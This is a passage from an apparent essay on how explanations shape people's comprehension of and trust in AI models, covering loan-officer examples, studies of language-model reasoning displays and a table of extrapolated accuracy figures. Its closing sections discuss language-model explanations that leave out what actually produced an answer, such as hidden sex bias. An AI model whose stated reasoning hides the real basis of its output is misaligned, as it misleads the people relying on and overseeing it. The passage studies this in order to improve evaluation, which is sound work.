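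Over months, a loan officer would also learn from the model's track record. Suppose she gives what a chart taught her as much weight as the outcomes of 20 loans. The chart would then account for half of her opinion of the model after 20 loans, and a tenth after 180. A short experiment could therefore correctly measure the effect of understanding the chart, but its result could greatly overstate the effect after a year.

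Bias could be an exception. The officer sees which approved applicants repay their loans, but she never learns whether the women the model refused would have repaid theirs, so after months of good results she could think highly of a biased model. She would still learn something from the chart that she can't learn from the track record, so understanding it might affect her trust as much after a year as on the first day.

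To find out, researchers would have to run the training experiment described earlier with officers who use the model at work, and measure their comprehension, trust and decisions repeatedly. A survey of long-standing users, such as Rehman's, can't replace this because people who came to distrust a system may have stopped using it, and the survey would miss them.

### From scoring models to language models

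Most experiments on comprehension and trust used models that sort cases into categories or estimate a number from a fixed set of features. A loan officer who learns how such a model treats working hours can apply that knowledge to the next applicant. But a language model can answer questions on almost any subject, so understanding one answer may reveal little about the next.

Palod and colleagues report that *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) found that people overestimate a language model's accuracy when they see the default explanations it writes for its own answers. They also cite Kim and colleagues, who found that a model's explanations made people rely more on both its correct and its incorrect answers. Showing sources, or revealing inconsistencies in the explanation, reduced reliance on the incorrect ones.

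How well an explanation works also depends on how often the model is right. Palod and colleagues chose answers so that exactly half were correct. We can apply the weighting rule to their results, with right and wrong answers as the subgroups, to estimate how often people would judge an answer correctly if the model were right 95% of the time. The table shows the results.

| What people saw with the answer | Model right 50% of the time | Model right 95% of the time |
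|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 54% | 60% |
| An argument that the answer was correct | 58% | 73% |
| The model's full reasoning text | 60% | 74% |
| A summary of that reasoning | 56% | 64% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 60% | 67% |

Arguments for and against do as well as the full reasoning text with the less accurate model, and slightly better than the one-sided argument. With the more accurate model, the one-sided argument does better than arguments for and against, because persuading people to accept an answer usually helps when the answer is usually right. It would still be the worse choice if accepting a wrong answer did far more harm than rejecting a right one.

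The second column assumes that people would accept the same share of right answers, and the same share of wrong ones, whatever the model's accuracy. That share would probably change if they knew the model's track record. The differences in the first column are small enough to be due to chance, since each figure comes from about 200 judgements.

Palod and colleagues found that results also depended on the person. The reasoning text and its summary seemed most helpful to people familiar with a problem. People who didn't think they could solve it did best with arguments for and against. This suggests one reason results from volunteers might not carry over to experts, who can follow and check the reasoning.

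### Finding mistakes in displayed reasoning

People may also prefer a kind of explanation that doesn't help them find mistakes. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) tested six ways of presenting a language model's reasoning with 50 people. The six were a direct answer without step-by-step reasoning, ordinary steps, reasoning whose answer had won a vote among several attempts, a plan followed by its execution, a series of smaller problems, and a general template applied to the question.

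The researchers used GPT-5 to produce reasoning for arithmetic, factual and logic problems, and kept 27 that it had solved correctly in all six formats. They then put one mistake, either a wrong calculation or a false premise, into each of 42 pieces of reasoning. Participants had to find the mistake and say what kind it was.

People preferred reasoning presented as plans or smaller problems, but they were better at finding mistakes in ordinary steps. The preferred formats also led people to mistake correct reasoning for wrong reasoning more often, and people tended to trust these formats without wanting to check them. As with the illusion of explanatory depth, an explanation that seems clear can leave people less able to judge what it explains.

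These results may not carry over to the mistakes that language models make on their own. Only 27 of 140 candidate problems passed the researchers' filter, and those 27 were probably easier than average. A mistake inserted into otherwise correct reasoning also contradicts the steps around it. When a model starts from a wrong interpretation of the question, the later steps may all be consistent with that interpretation, with no single step that looks wrong.

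### Text that doesn't show how the model reached its answer

SHAP and LIME scores can be misleading, but they are calculated from the model's behaviour. A language model's explanation of its answer is more generated text, with no guarantee that it describes what produced the answer. Lim and colleagues cite evidence that even step-by-step reasoning can leave out the factors that determined the answer. Palod and colleagues say that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show users what appears to be a summary of the reasoning instead of the reasoning itself.

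"Comprehension" can therefore mean understanding the argument for an answer or understanding what made the model give that answer. Someone who understands a correct feature attribution learns what made the model give its output, but someone can follow every sentence of a language model's explanation and learn only the argument for the answer.

For some questions, a valid argument is enough to justify trusting the answer. If a language model gives a valid proof of a theorem, the theorem is true, however the model found the proof. Someone who understands the proof has a good reason to trust that answer, but not necessarily the model's next answer.

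By contrast, suppose a language model recommends refusing a woman's loan application and writes that she has been in her job for only four months. The loan officer can check that this is true and that bank policy treats it as a risk, but can't tell from the text whether the model would have approved a man with the same record. If the explanation leads the officer to trust the model more, a researcher who tested the officer's understanding of the text would conclude that better comprehension had raised trust, even though the officer knew nothing about any bias.

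People don't seem to notice unfaithful explanations unaided. Palod and colleagues cite a study by Sharma and colleagues in which people who saw only one answer at a time rated answers with unfaithful explanations as just as trustworthy as answers with genuine ones. The finding that people trust a biased model less when they understand it may therefore not carry over to language models that write their own explanations, because those explanations can leave out the fact that would have lowered people's trust.

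A comprehension test for such a system would have to include questions whose answers aren't in the text. The researcher could show the officer the application and the model's explanation, then ask what the model would recommend if the applicant were a man. The researcher could find the right answer by running the model on many pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's sex. An officer who had read only the explanation would have to guess, and her score would show that she hadn't understood the model, even if she had understood the text.
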